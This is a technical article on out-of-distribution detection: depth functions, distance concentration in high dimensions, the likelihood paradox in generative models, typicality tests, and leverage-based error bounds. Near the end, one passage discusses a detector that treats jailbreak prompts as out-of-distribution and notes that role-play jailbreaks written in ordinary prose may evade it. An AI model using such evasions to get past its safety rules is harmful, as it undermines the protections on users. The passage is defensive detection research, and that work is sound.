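Lens depth is the probability that two random data points are farther apart than either is from $x$:

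$$LD(x) = P\big(\lVert X_1 - X_2 \rVert \ge \max\{\lVert x - X_1 \rVert,\, \lVert x - X_2 \rVert\}\big)$$

The name comes from the region where $x$ must lie, which is the lens-shaped overlap of two balls. Each ball is centred on one of the two data points and reaches as far as the other. The sample version is the share of pairs of training points whose lens contains $x$. In the triangle example, (1, 1) is in the lens of all three pairs and has depth 1. The point (3, 3) is in the lens of only one pair, (4, 0) and (0, 4), so its depth is ⅓.

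A new point drawn from the same continuous distribution as the data has an average lens depth of ⅓. It forms a triangle with two random data points, and it is in their lens exactly when it is opposite the longest side. All three points come from the same distribution, so each has a ⅓ chance of being opposite that side.

Checking every pair takes about $n^2$ operations. By contrast, finding the exact half-space depth of a point in arbitrary dimensions is NP-hard (*Anomaly Detection based on Markov Data*, 2024), so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Lens depth also needs only distances, and *Statistical depth in abstract metric spaces* (2021) extends it to any space with a distance. In such a space, a point is deep if it is likely to lie "between" two random data points.

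### A standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions

To be useful, a depth must differ between ordinary and unusual inputs by more than it varies among ordinary ones. An average of ¼ or ⅓ is not enough, because a score that gave every input the same value could also have that average.

Consider a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions, where a typical draw lies 22.6 from the centre, and a point at $r$ times that distance. The triangle argument for spatial depth now has sides in the ratio $r$ to 1. For rank-weighted depth, the new point's projection onto a random direction behaves like $r$ times a standard normal variable. The depth is then the chance that another standard normal variable exceeds that projection's absolute value, which corresponds to a wedge of the plane. The results are

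$$SD \approx 1 - \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad D_{IRW} \approx \frac{\arctan(1/r)}{\pi}.$$

| Distance from centre | Spatial depth | Rank-weighted depth | Lens depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Typical (22.6) | 0.293 | 0.250 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 times typical | 0.260 | 0.235 | about 0.02 |
| 1.5 times typical | 0.168 | 0.187 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Middle two-thirds of ordinary draws | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.245 to 0.255 | 0.16 to 0.51 |

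Spatial depth falls by 0.125 between the typical distance from the centre and 1.5 times that distance. Its standard deviation among ordinary draws is only 0.011, because their distances vary by about 3%, so the drop is about 11 standard deviations. For rank-weighted depth, the drop is about 13 standard deviations with unlimited directions and about 9 with 1,000 directions.

The sampling error of spatial depth is much smaller than the gap. With 1,000 training points, the error in the average arrow is typically 0.022 long, but most of it points sideways and barely changes the arrow's length, so the error in the depth is below 0.001. Even with 100 training points, far fewer than the number of dimensions, the error in the depth is only about 0.004.

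For this distribution, spatial and rank-weighted depth both fall steadily with distance from the centre, so they rank inputs exactly as that distance does. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, they don't require a covariance matrix. They are also less sensitive to a few extreme training points, because each arrow has length one and each rank counts equally, however far away the point is.

Plain lens depth, by contrast, can separate distant points from ordinary ones in this example, but it cannot rank the distant points among themselves. The squared distance between two random data points is about 1,024, and the squared distance from a data point to a new point at 1.5 times the typical radius is about 1,664. The difference has a standard deviation of only about 90, so practically no pair has the new point in its lens. A sample of 1,000 training points has 499,500 pairs, and for a point beyond about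 1.3 times the typical radius, very probably none of those pairs would have it in their lens.

### Distance concentration

Lens depth drops sharply because distances in high dimensions tend to become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. Two random draws from the 512-dimensional Gaussian are about 32 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 training points, the nearest to a new input is about 29 away and the farthest about 35. This seems to undermine any measure of position, since the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the other points.

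Simulations by Dutta and Ghosh show how badly a method can fail as a result. One of their tests had two classes in 100 dimensions, a standard Gaussian and a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 4 in every coordinate. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier got 49.99% of new points wrong, about the same as guessing. The typical squared distances explain why:

| New point from | To the tight class | To the wide class |
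|---|---|---|
| Tight class | 200 | 600 |
| Wide class | 600 | 800 |

A point from the wide class is closer to the tight class than to its own, so the classifier assigned nearly every point to the tight class. The distances still identify the class, because the pair 200 and 600 is easy to tell from the pair 600 and 800. Dutta and Ghosh fitted a classifier to each point's spatial depths in the two classes, and it made no errors.

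The same reasoning applies to unfamiliar inputs. A point at 1.5 times the typical radius is about 41 units from nearly every training point, while an ordinary new input is about 32 units away. Concentration makes the distances from one input to the training points similar, but it also makes a shift in their common value easier to detect.

How strongly distances concentrate depends on the effective dimension of the data, not on the number of coordinates. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of a Gaussian, the effective dimension is

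$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

and the standard deviation of the distance between two draws, as a share of the average, is about $1/\sqrt{2 d_{\text{eff}}}$ when $d_{\text{eff}}$ is large. With equal variances, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is simply $d$. Brownian motion, a model of a randomly wandering curve, has infinitely many coordinates but an effective dimension of only 1.5, because a single component carries 81% of the variance.

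Chakraborty and Chaudhuri prove that the spatial depths of new draws cover the whole range from 0 to 1, even in infinitely many dimensions, if the total variance is finite and the coordinates meet a mild condition on their dependence. They also drew 50 points from a 4,000-dimensional Gaussian in which the first coordinate carried 92% of the variance. Half-space depth and projection depth were zero for every point, while the spatial depths were well spread out.

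Real data gave a similar result. In measurements of 2,000 genes from 40 colon tumours and 22 samples of normal tissue, every tumour sample had a higher spatial depth among the tumours than among the normal samples. All but two of the normal samples were deeper among the normal ones.

The contrast also depends on how many coordinates are shifted. In the 512-dimensional Gaussian, an ordinary draw's squared distance from the centre has a standard deviation of 32. Moving $m$ coordinates by $\delta$ standard deviations each adds $m\delta^2$ to it on average. A shift of one standard deviation in all 512 coordinates adds 512, which is 16 times the standard deviation of the squared distance. The same shift in only 16 coordinates adds 16, which is half of it.

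A large shift in a single coordinate can therefore go unnoticed. If one coordinate moves by five standard deviations, spatial depth falls from 0.293 to about 0.285, a drop smaller than its standard deviation among ordinary draws. Rank-weighted depth has the same problem, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the shifted coordinate. Checking each coordinate separately would detect the shift easily, since only about one ordinary draw in 3,400 has any coordinate that extreme.

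Mahalanobis distance also adds up contributions from every direction, so it dilutes the shift too. The version of projection depth that is a function of Mahalanobis distance has the same problem.

### High depth where there are no data

Mozharovskyi and Valla also require that a depth function never rise as a point moves in a straight line away from the deepest point. A gap in the middle of the data therefore cannot have lower depth than the data around it.

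If the data are spread evenly around a ring, the centre has a spatial depth of 1, a rank-weighted depth of 0.5 and a lens depth of 0.67, while points on the ring have depths of 0.36, 0.25 and 0.33 respectively. The centre of the 512-dimensional Gaussian also has the highest depth, although almost no draws land near it.

Separate clusters cause the same problem. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*, simulated three Gaussian clusters and found that lens depth was high in the empty space between them. To avoid this, they compute the depth within each class and keep the highest value. This works when the training data have class labels and each class forms one cluster.

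Local depths avoid the need for labels by giving nearby training points more weight. Dutta and Ghosh weight each arrow in spatial depth by a function that falls off over a distance $h$. For small $h$, the result approaches the probability density up to a constant, so it is low in the gaps. But estimating it then takes as much data as estimating a density, which is very hard in high dimensions. They also prove that if $h$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$, the local depth of every point tends to zero. *β-integrated local depth and corresponding partitioned local depth representation* (2025) averages a different local depth over a range of neighbourhood sizes, so the result does not depend on one size.

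*Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) treats depth as a classification problem. The task is to separate the new point from the data with a linear classifier, with half the total weight on the point and half on the data. The point's half-space depth is twice the error rate of the best such classifier. In this view, the collapse of half-space depth in high dimensions is a form of overfitting by the classifier.

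Penalising large weights in the classifier prevents this collapse, and a more flexible classifier can adapt to clusters. On 400 points in two clusters, several such classifiers gave high depth near the centre of each cluster and lower depth farther away. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi compared the depth rankings with the true density only for data with up to eight dimensions.

### Fermat distance

Another approach keeps lens depth but changes the distance. Fermat distance is the length of the shortest path between two points when travel through sparse regions costs more:

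$$D(x, y) = \inf_{\gamma} \int_{\gamma} f^{-\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is any path from $x$ to $y$, $f$ is the density of the data, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the distance favours paths through dense regions. In practice the density is unknown, so Nguyen and colleagues use paths that hop between training points. They raise the Euclidean length of each hop to a power $\alpha$ and add up the results, and the distance is the smallest sum over all such paths. With $\alpha = 1$, a direct hop always gives the smallest sum, but a larger $\alpha$ penalises long hops.

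For example, suppose the training points form a horseshoe with its tips 3 apart, and going from tip to tip along the curve takes 20 hops of 0.5. With $\alpha = 3$, a direct hop across the gap has length $3^3 = 27$, while the 20 short hops have a total length of $20 \times 0.5^3 = 2.5$. The distance between the tips is the smaller total, 2.5.

The original sample version replaces a new point with its nearest training point without counting the gap between them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the new point therefore has the same lens depth as its nearest training point, however far apart the two are. They correct this by adding a term for the step from the new point to the data.

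In the horseshoe example, a point halfway between the tips is 1.5 from each in Euclidean distance, so its path distance to any training point is at least 3.4. No two training points are more than 2.5 apart in path distance, so the point's lens depth is zero. With Euclidean distance, the point would be in the lens of the two tips and of many other pairs.

Computing Fermat distance requires finding the shortest paths between training points, and computing lens depth then requires checking every pair of points. To reduce the computation, Nguyen and colleagues replace the thousands of training examples in each class with 1,000 or 1,500 cluster centres.

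The method helps most when the data lie along a curve or surface of low intrinsic dimension, where many short hops are available. If the data fill all 512 dimensions evenly, nearly every hop has a length close to 32. Even with $\alpha = 7$, the value Nguyen and colleagues use for their neural networks, a path of two hops of 30 has a greater Fermat length than one hop of 32. For most pairs the direct hop is then the shortest path, and Fermat distance ranks them just as Euclidean distance does. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on networks whose last feature layer they had narrowed from 256 dimensions to 25 to save computation.

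## Likelihood and typical sets

A probability density measures probability per unit of volume. A region of high density can therefore hold almost none of the data if its volume is small enough. In high dimensions, this often happens around the densest point.

Draws from a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions lie about 22.6 from the origin, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density peaks at the origin, where it is about $10^{111}$ times as high as at a typical draw, yet the origin is about 32 standard deviations from where the draws land. A ball centered at the origin with half the typical radius contains fewer than one draw in $10^{70}$, because halving the radius divides the volume by $2^{512}$, or about $10^{154}$, which outweighs the higher density inside.

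Density therefore shares the weakness of depth functions, which also score the origin highest.

### The typical set

The typical set, an idea from information theory, leaves the origin out. The information content of a point $x$ is $-\log p(x)$, which is large where the density $p$ is low. Its average over the distribution is the entropy $H$. A sequence of $N$ independent draws belongs to the typical set if its average information content is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

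$$\left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n) \; - \; H \right| \le \epsilon$$

As $N$ grows, the chance that a sequence of draws meets this condition approaches 1, however small the margin.

For a single draw from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the condition reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,d - \lVert x \rVert^2\,\big| \le \epsilon$, which describes a shell around the origin. In 512 dimensions with $\epsilon = 32$, the shell extends from 21.2 to 24.0 from the origin and contains about 95% of draws. The origin is outside the shell because its negative log-density is 256 below the entropy. One draw is enough because its 512 independent coordinates act like a long sequence of draws.

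### The likelihood paradox

Some generative models estimate the density of their training data. The density that such a model assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood. An old proposal for catching unfamiliar inputs was to refuse any with a low likelihood, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely.

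"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" tested Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), on pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The likelihoods are given in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 pixel values in each image, that gap makes the density at a typical house number about $10^{994}$ times as high as at a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

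The same thing happened with greyscale images. A model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) used 2.958 bits for new clothing and 1.833 for handwritten digits (MNIST). PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods. The effect goes only one way, however, since a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

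A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns each image into a vector of the same length, trained so that these vectors resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. Its log-likelihood has two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det J_f(x) \right|$$

The first part is the Gaussian log density of the vector, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches volume near $x$. Images of house numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first part and much higher on the second. But the stretching cannot be the whole cause, because a version of Glow with the same correction for every image still assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers.

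### A test for typicality

The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, despite the high likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, took this as a sign that house numbers are like the origin of the Gaussian, dense but outside the typical set. Their test rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low:

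1. Average $-\log p(x)$ over the training images to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of $M$ images, with replacement, from a validation set that the model did not train on. For each batch, record how far its average $-\log p(x)$ lies from the estimated entropy.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these gaps as the threshold. This resampling procedure is called the bootstrap.
4. Compute the same gap for a new batch of $M$ images, and call the batch out-of-distribution if the gap exceeds the threshold.

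In principle the model's own samples could supply the entropy estimate, but the training images gave markedly better detection.

Averaging over a batch of 25 images reduces random variation to a fifth of that of a single value, while a systematic difference between two data sets stays the same size. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test detected with Glow. The test wrongly rejected at most 2% of familiar batches.

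| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test cannot distinguish two data sets that have the same average likelihood. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected only about 20% of batches from the similar set CIFAR-100, even with 150 images per batch. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR images lay closer to the estimated entropy than new faces did, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the faces.

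Detection also depends on the choice of model. A PixelCNN trained on clothing detected 1% of the batches of 25 letters, while a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing detected 99% of the batches of two letters.

Batch tests are also poorly suited to deciding whether to trust a model on one input. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) tried a similar two-sided test on single images, ranking each by how far its likelihood was from the median for familiar images. For autoregressive models, which predict each pixel from earlier ones, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69. Against celebrity faces, which had lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77.

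### Why simpler images get higher likelihoods

The typicality explanation is that training images make up for their lower density by occupying a vastly larger volume. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, show the same pattern. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) presents a sampler that steers towards high density. It produced blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data had no cartoons. These images had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, but ordinary sampling never produced anything like them.

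Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood. Across 1,344 face images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by its compressed file size. Six-sevenths of the images were blurred, some heavily, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be among ordinary photographs.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the preference for simple images with an identity. If the inputs come from a distribution $q$ and the model's density is $p$, then

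$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(X)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q).$$

The first term is a penalty for the mismatch between $q$ and $p$, and the second is the entropy of the inputs. The mismatch lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs, but if their entropy is low enough they still have a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the unfamiliar inputs are Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The mismatch lowers their log-likelihood by about 977 and the lower entropy raises it by about 2,129, so their density is about $10^{500}$ times that of samples from the model.

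The identity also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract the log-likelihood under a second model. This cancels the entropy term on average and leaves only the difference between the two mismatches. Results depend on the second model. When Wang and colleagues used an image compressor as the second model, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.86. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) tested a different likelihood ratio, which reached only 0.299. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) studies how manipulating entropy changes the likelihood gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

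Another explanation is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be very similar, so a model learns to assign high likelihood to small differences between them. An image that is even smoother than the training images then gets a higher likelihood. Wang and colleagues showed that this also happens without a neural network, by fitting a multivariate Gaussian, which captures only the mean and the correlations between pixels, to CIFAR-10. Its likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting images of house numbers, which means that in about 98% of pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one house-number image, the house-number image got the higher likelihood.

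Their detector tests for dependence between pixels that the model does not capture. It predicts each pixel from earlier ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, which they should not be for images like the training data. With the same linear model, this test raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.02 to 0.95, but for celebrity faces it reached only 0.67, below the 0.77 of plain likelihood.

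A linear model's success on these benchmarks is a reason to doubt them. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in their low-level pixel statistics, so a detector can separate them without recognising what either picture shows.

### Local intrinsic dimension as a detector

Kamkari and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Simple images lie near a low-dimensional surface, and a model can assign very high density to a thin layer around that surface without assigning much probability to the layer.

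They illustrate this with a mixture of two flattened Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one is wide in two directions, like a sheet, and the other in only one, like a thread. If both have a standard deviation of 1 in their wide directions and one billionth in their narrow ones, and only one draw in a million comes from the thread, the density at the thread's centre is still about 1,000 times the density at the sheet's centre.

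A point's local intrinsic dimension is the number of wide directions around it. Kamkari and colleagues estimate it for a flow by counting the Jacobian matrix's singular values above a cut-off. The Jacobian describes how the image responds to small changes in the Gaussian vector, and each singular value above the cut-off corresponds to a direction in which the image can move appreciably.

For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the surface, so the number of independent directions among them estimates how many dimensions lie off the surface. Subtracting that number from the total number of dimensions gives the local dimension. In both cases they set the cut-off using only training images.

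Their detector accepts an input only if its likelihood and its local dimension are both high enough. An input with high likelihood and low dimension is rejected as dense but nearly empty. The AUROC rose sharply in the cases where likelihood had failed:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Flow: likelihood alone | Flow: with dimension | Diffusion: likelihood alone | Diffusion: with dimension |
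|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These figures are somewhat generous because the calculation uses the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires the unfamiliar images. A detector tuned only on familiar data might do worse. The dimension estimates for diffusion models also differ greatly from those of established methods, although detection needs only their ranking.

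Kamkari and colleagues disagree with the typicality and entropy explanations' assumption that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. They think it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The true density of CIFAR-10 would then be near zero at every SVHN house number, and the paradox would not arise in a perfect model. On this view, the trained model assigns too much density to house numbers, but only in a region so small that the error hardly affects its samples.

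### Objections to the typical set

The entropy condition can be defined for any density, but it describes where single draws land only if their information content concentrates near its average. Wang and colleagues know of guarantees of this concentration only for log-concave distributions and stationary ergodic processes, neither of which describes natural images. A stationary ergodic process is roughly one whose statistics stay the same along a sequence and can be learned from one long stretch of it.

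A narrow band around the entropy can exclude nearly all the data when the distribution is a mixture. Suppose half the draws come from a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions and half from one with twice the standard deviation. Their information content clusters around two values 355 nats apart, each with a spread of about 16. The entropy is midway between them, where there are almost no draws.

Photographs also lack this concentration. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network related to diffusion models to output log density directly. Across 50,000 greyscale ImageNet test images with 4,096 pixels each, the highest density was about $10^{14,000}$ times the lowest. The ratio would be around $10^{170}$ for the same number of draws from a Gaussian of that dimension. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000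 images gave nearly identical values, so the spread is not specific to one training set, although both networks could share a bias.

The photographs with the highest density showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest were full of fine texture. Guth and colleagues also found that images with higher density had lower-dimensional neighborhoods. This supports the link between density and dimension that Kamkari and colleagues rely on, but the link also holds among familiar images, so a detector that rejects low-dimensional inputs may reject an ordinary photograph of a cup on a white table.

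The typical set also depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density is not enough to identify anomalies, because re-expressing the data changes the density. Rescaling all the data by a constant keeps the same data in the typical set, since it shifts every log density and the entropy by the same amount. But storing the square root of each pixel's brightness changes the log density of a dark image by a different amount from that of a bright one. The ranking of images by density can therefore change even though the images are the same, and so can the typical set.

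For flows, an alternative is to test typicality on the Gaussian vector $f(x)$, where the shell is known exactly. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, point out that this test uses only the vector's length. In five dimensions, the vector $(\sqrt{5}, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has exactly the typical length, so it passes. In 512 dimensions, so does a vector with one coordinate of 22.6 and zeros elsewhere, although a standard normal variable reaches 22.6 with probability of about $10^{-113}$.

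The method uses the vector's distance from the shell only as a penalty. It shifts the vector in proportion to the square of that distance, maps it back to an image, and measures how far that image is from the original. Even without a shift, rounding errors make the reconstruction less accurate for images away from the training data. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the average AUROC was above 0.95.

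More recent work applies typicality to single inputs and to text. *SCOPED* (2025) tests single inputs with diffusion models and sets its threshold from familiar data instead of a theoretical margin. *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses vectors that represent text and describes a shell around their mean that holds 90% of the data. It treats jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety rules, as out-of-distribution by definition, on the grounds that they must deviate from natural language. This claim is doubtful for role-playing jailbreaks, which people can write in ordinary prose.

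## What theory says about the link between position and error

No measure of position can limit a model's error without an assumption about the target or the learner. Take any function $g$ that fits the training data, and a new input $x$ at distance $r$ from its nearest training point. For any value $v$, the function

$$\tilde g(z) = g(z) + (v - g(x)) \max\{0,\; 1 - \lVert z - x \rVert / r\}$$

fits the data equally well, because the added cone is zero at every training point, and it equals $v$ at $x$. The data therefore allow every value at $x$. The argument works just as well inside the convex hull or at a point of high depth, as long as $x$ is not itself a training point. It also applies to goals that earn the same reward throughout training.

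Assuming that the target changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance rules out most of these functions. Two functions that satisfy this assumption and agree on the training data can differ at $x$ by at most $2Lr$. In the triangle example with $L = 1$, they can differ by up to 0.28 at (−0.1, −0.1), outside the hull, and by up to 3.77 at the centre, inside it.

A different assumption can reverse the ranking. *Exactness at Inference* describes an experiment with the target $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$. The 1,200 training points were between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test points were between 2.2 and 4. The target repeats whenever $x^2 + y^2$ grows by $2\pi$, so a learner that knows the period can match 56.3% of the test points to values that the training data covered. Those points were farther from the training data on average than the rest (1.16 against 0.82). Nearest-neighbour distance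 was therefore worse than chance at detecting the test points that could not be matched, with an AUROC of 0.31.

A program that searched over formulas recovered the sine law and made almost no error on the matched points. An ensemble of six ordinary networks had errors above 4 on both groups, although the target stays between −1 and 1. For the networks, a large distance correctly indicated large error. The link between position and error therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

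### Leverage in linear regression

In linear regression, an input's position determines the expected squared error exactly. Suppose each label is $y_i = w \cdot \phi_i + \epsilon_i$, where $\phi_i$ is a vector of $d$ features and the noise terms are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. Least squares estimates the weights as

$$\hat w = (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top y = w + (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top \epsilon.$$

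The prediction at a new input with features $\phi$ therefore misses the true value by $\phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top \epsilon$. This error averages zero, and its variance is $\sigma^2 h(\phi)$, where

$$h(\phi) = \phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi$$

is the leverage. If the model has a constant term, leverage equals $1/n + D^2/(n-1)$, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. Mahalanobis distance thus ranks inputs perfectly by expected error when the target is linear in the features and the noise is the same everywhere. Models of the forces between atoms use a relative of leverage, the extrapolation grade.

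Leverage remains informative where the hull does not. If the features are independent standard Gaussians, $(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}$ averages $I/(n-d-1)$ and $\lVert \phi \rVert^2$ averages $d$, so a fresh input has an expected leverage of $d/(n-d-1)$. With 512 features this is $512/(n-513)$:

| Training examples | Chance that a new input is in the hull | Expected leverage | Standard deviation of the prediction, if the noise has standard deviation 1 |
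|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | below 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 600 | below 10⁻⁷⁰ | 5.9 | 2.4 |

A new input is outside the hull in both cases, but the prediction's variance differs by a factor of about 570. With 600 examples the model has barely more equations than unknowns, so it fits much of the noise.

Leverage is less useful for ranking ordinary inputs against each other, because with 50,000 examples it varies by only about 6% from one fresh draw to the next. But an input at 1.5 times the typical distance from the centre has 2.25 times the typical leverage, so it stands out clearly.

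Leverage also leaves out any error that comes from using the wrong kind of model. Suppose we fit a straight line to $x^2$ at 50,000 points spread evenly between −3 and 3. The best line is flat at a height of 3, so its error at $x = 6$ is 33. The leverage there is 0.00026, because noise in the labels hardly moves the line.

### Ridge regression and Gaussian processes

Like half-space depth, leverage does not change when a direction is rescaled. A point with five informative features and 95 features of very faint noise therefore has the same expected leverage as a point with 100 informative features. With 1,000 examples, that expected leverage is 0.11, compared with 0.005 when only the five informative features are used.

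Ridge regression avoids this by penalising large weights. It replaces $\Phi^\top \Phi$ with $A = \Phi^\top \Phi + \lambda I$, which has an inverse even when there are more features than examples. The penalty makes the predictions less sensitive to noise but pulls them towards zero. If the true weights are themselves random, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, the two sources of error add up to

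$$\sigma^2\, \phi^\top A^{-1} \phi = \sigma^2 \sum_j \frac{\phi_j^2}{s_j + \lambda},$$

where $\phi_j$ is the input's component along the $j$-th principal direction and $s_j$ is the sum of the squared training components in that direction. Faint directions now add almost nothing unless the new input is unusually large in them.

Along a direction that is absent from the training data, $s_j = 0$ and the expected squared error is $\tau^2 \phi_j^2$, all of which is bias. The ridge prediction does not depend on that direction, whatever the noise in the labels, so refitting the model on new labels would not change the prediction there. A score that measures only the variance of the prediction would therefore miss this error.

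Gaussian-process regression extends the calculation to curved functions. It assumes that the target is a random function whose values at $x$ and $x'$ have covariance $k(x, x')$. After training, the remaining variance at $x$ is

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x,$$

where $k_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the training points and $K$ holds those among the training points. The labels do not appear in the formula, so $v$ is purely a measure of position. With $k(x,x') = \tau^2\, \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$ it is exactly the ridge expression above.

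A common kernel is $k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2\ell^2}$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can vary. A poor choice of $\ell$ gives nearly all new inputs about the same score, much as the hull does. With 1,000 training points from the 512-dimensional Gaussian and $\ell = 8$, training reduces the variance at a typical new input by less than 0.1%, because the input is about 32 away from each training point. A longer length scale restores the differences between inputs, but is justified only if the target function varies that slowly.

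*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) proves that the predictions of kernel ridge regression, which are the same as a Gaussian process's, can be close to the best possible under distribution shift. The theorem requires a well-chosen penalty and a limit on how many times more common an input can be in use than in training.

For a neural network, these results suggest computing leverage or its ridge version from the last layer's features, since the output is linear in them. But the formulas treat the features as fixed, even though the network learned them from the same data. They also assume that the target is linear in the features, which is false if the network maps dogs to the same features as cats. The dogs then get low leverage but the wrong label.

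### Smooth targets and nearby training mass

If the target is merely smooth, nearby training points can take the place of a linear model. Predict the average label of the $k$ nearest training points. If the target changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error at $x$ is at most

$$L^2 d_k(x)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k},$$

where $d_k(x)$ is the k-nearest-neighbour distance. The first term covers the difference between the target at $x$ and at its neighbours, and the second covers noise.

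Distance concentration makes this guarantee weak in high dimensions. In the 512-dimensional Gaussian, the nearest of 1,000 training points gives only a slightly tighter error bound than one picked at random.

A network can satisfy a similar guarantee outside the region it was built for. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (2024) proves that for any continuous target on a cube, some ReLU network approximates it and is about as regular. Its regularity limits how fast the error can grow with distance from the cube. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but training may find a different one.

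Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, fix a radius $h$ instead of a number of neighbours. Their estimator averages the labels of all training points within $h$ of the input, and predicts zero if there are none. They allow targets for which $|f(x) - f(z)| \le L \lVert x - z \rVert^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The expected squared error at $x$ is then at most

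$$L^2 h^{2\beta} + \frac{4\sigma^2 + M^2}{n\, P(B(x,h))},$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the target and $P(B(x,h))$ is the share of the training distribution within $h$ of $x$. The denominator is the expected number of training points in that ball. Averaging over the test distribution $Q$ gives their measure of the shift:

$$\rho_h(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q} \left[ \frac{1}{P(B(X,h))} \right]$$

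Despite the name "similarity measure", a larger value means a harder shift. If $\rho_h$ grows no faster than $h^{-\alpha}$ as the radius shrinks, setting $h$ near $n^{-1/(2\beta+\alpha)}$ balances the two error terms and gives an average squared error of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\alpha)}.$$

Pathak and colleagues prove that, for inputs on an interval, no method can improve on this rate for the hardest pair of distributions with a given $\alpha$.

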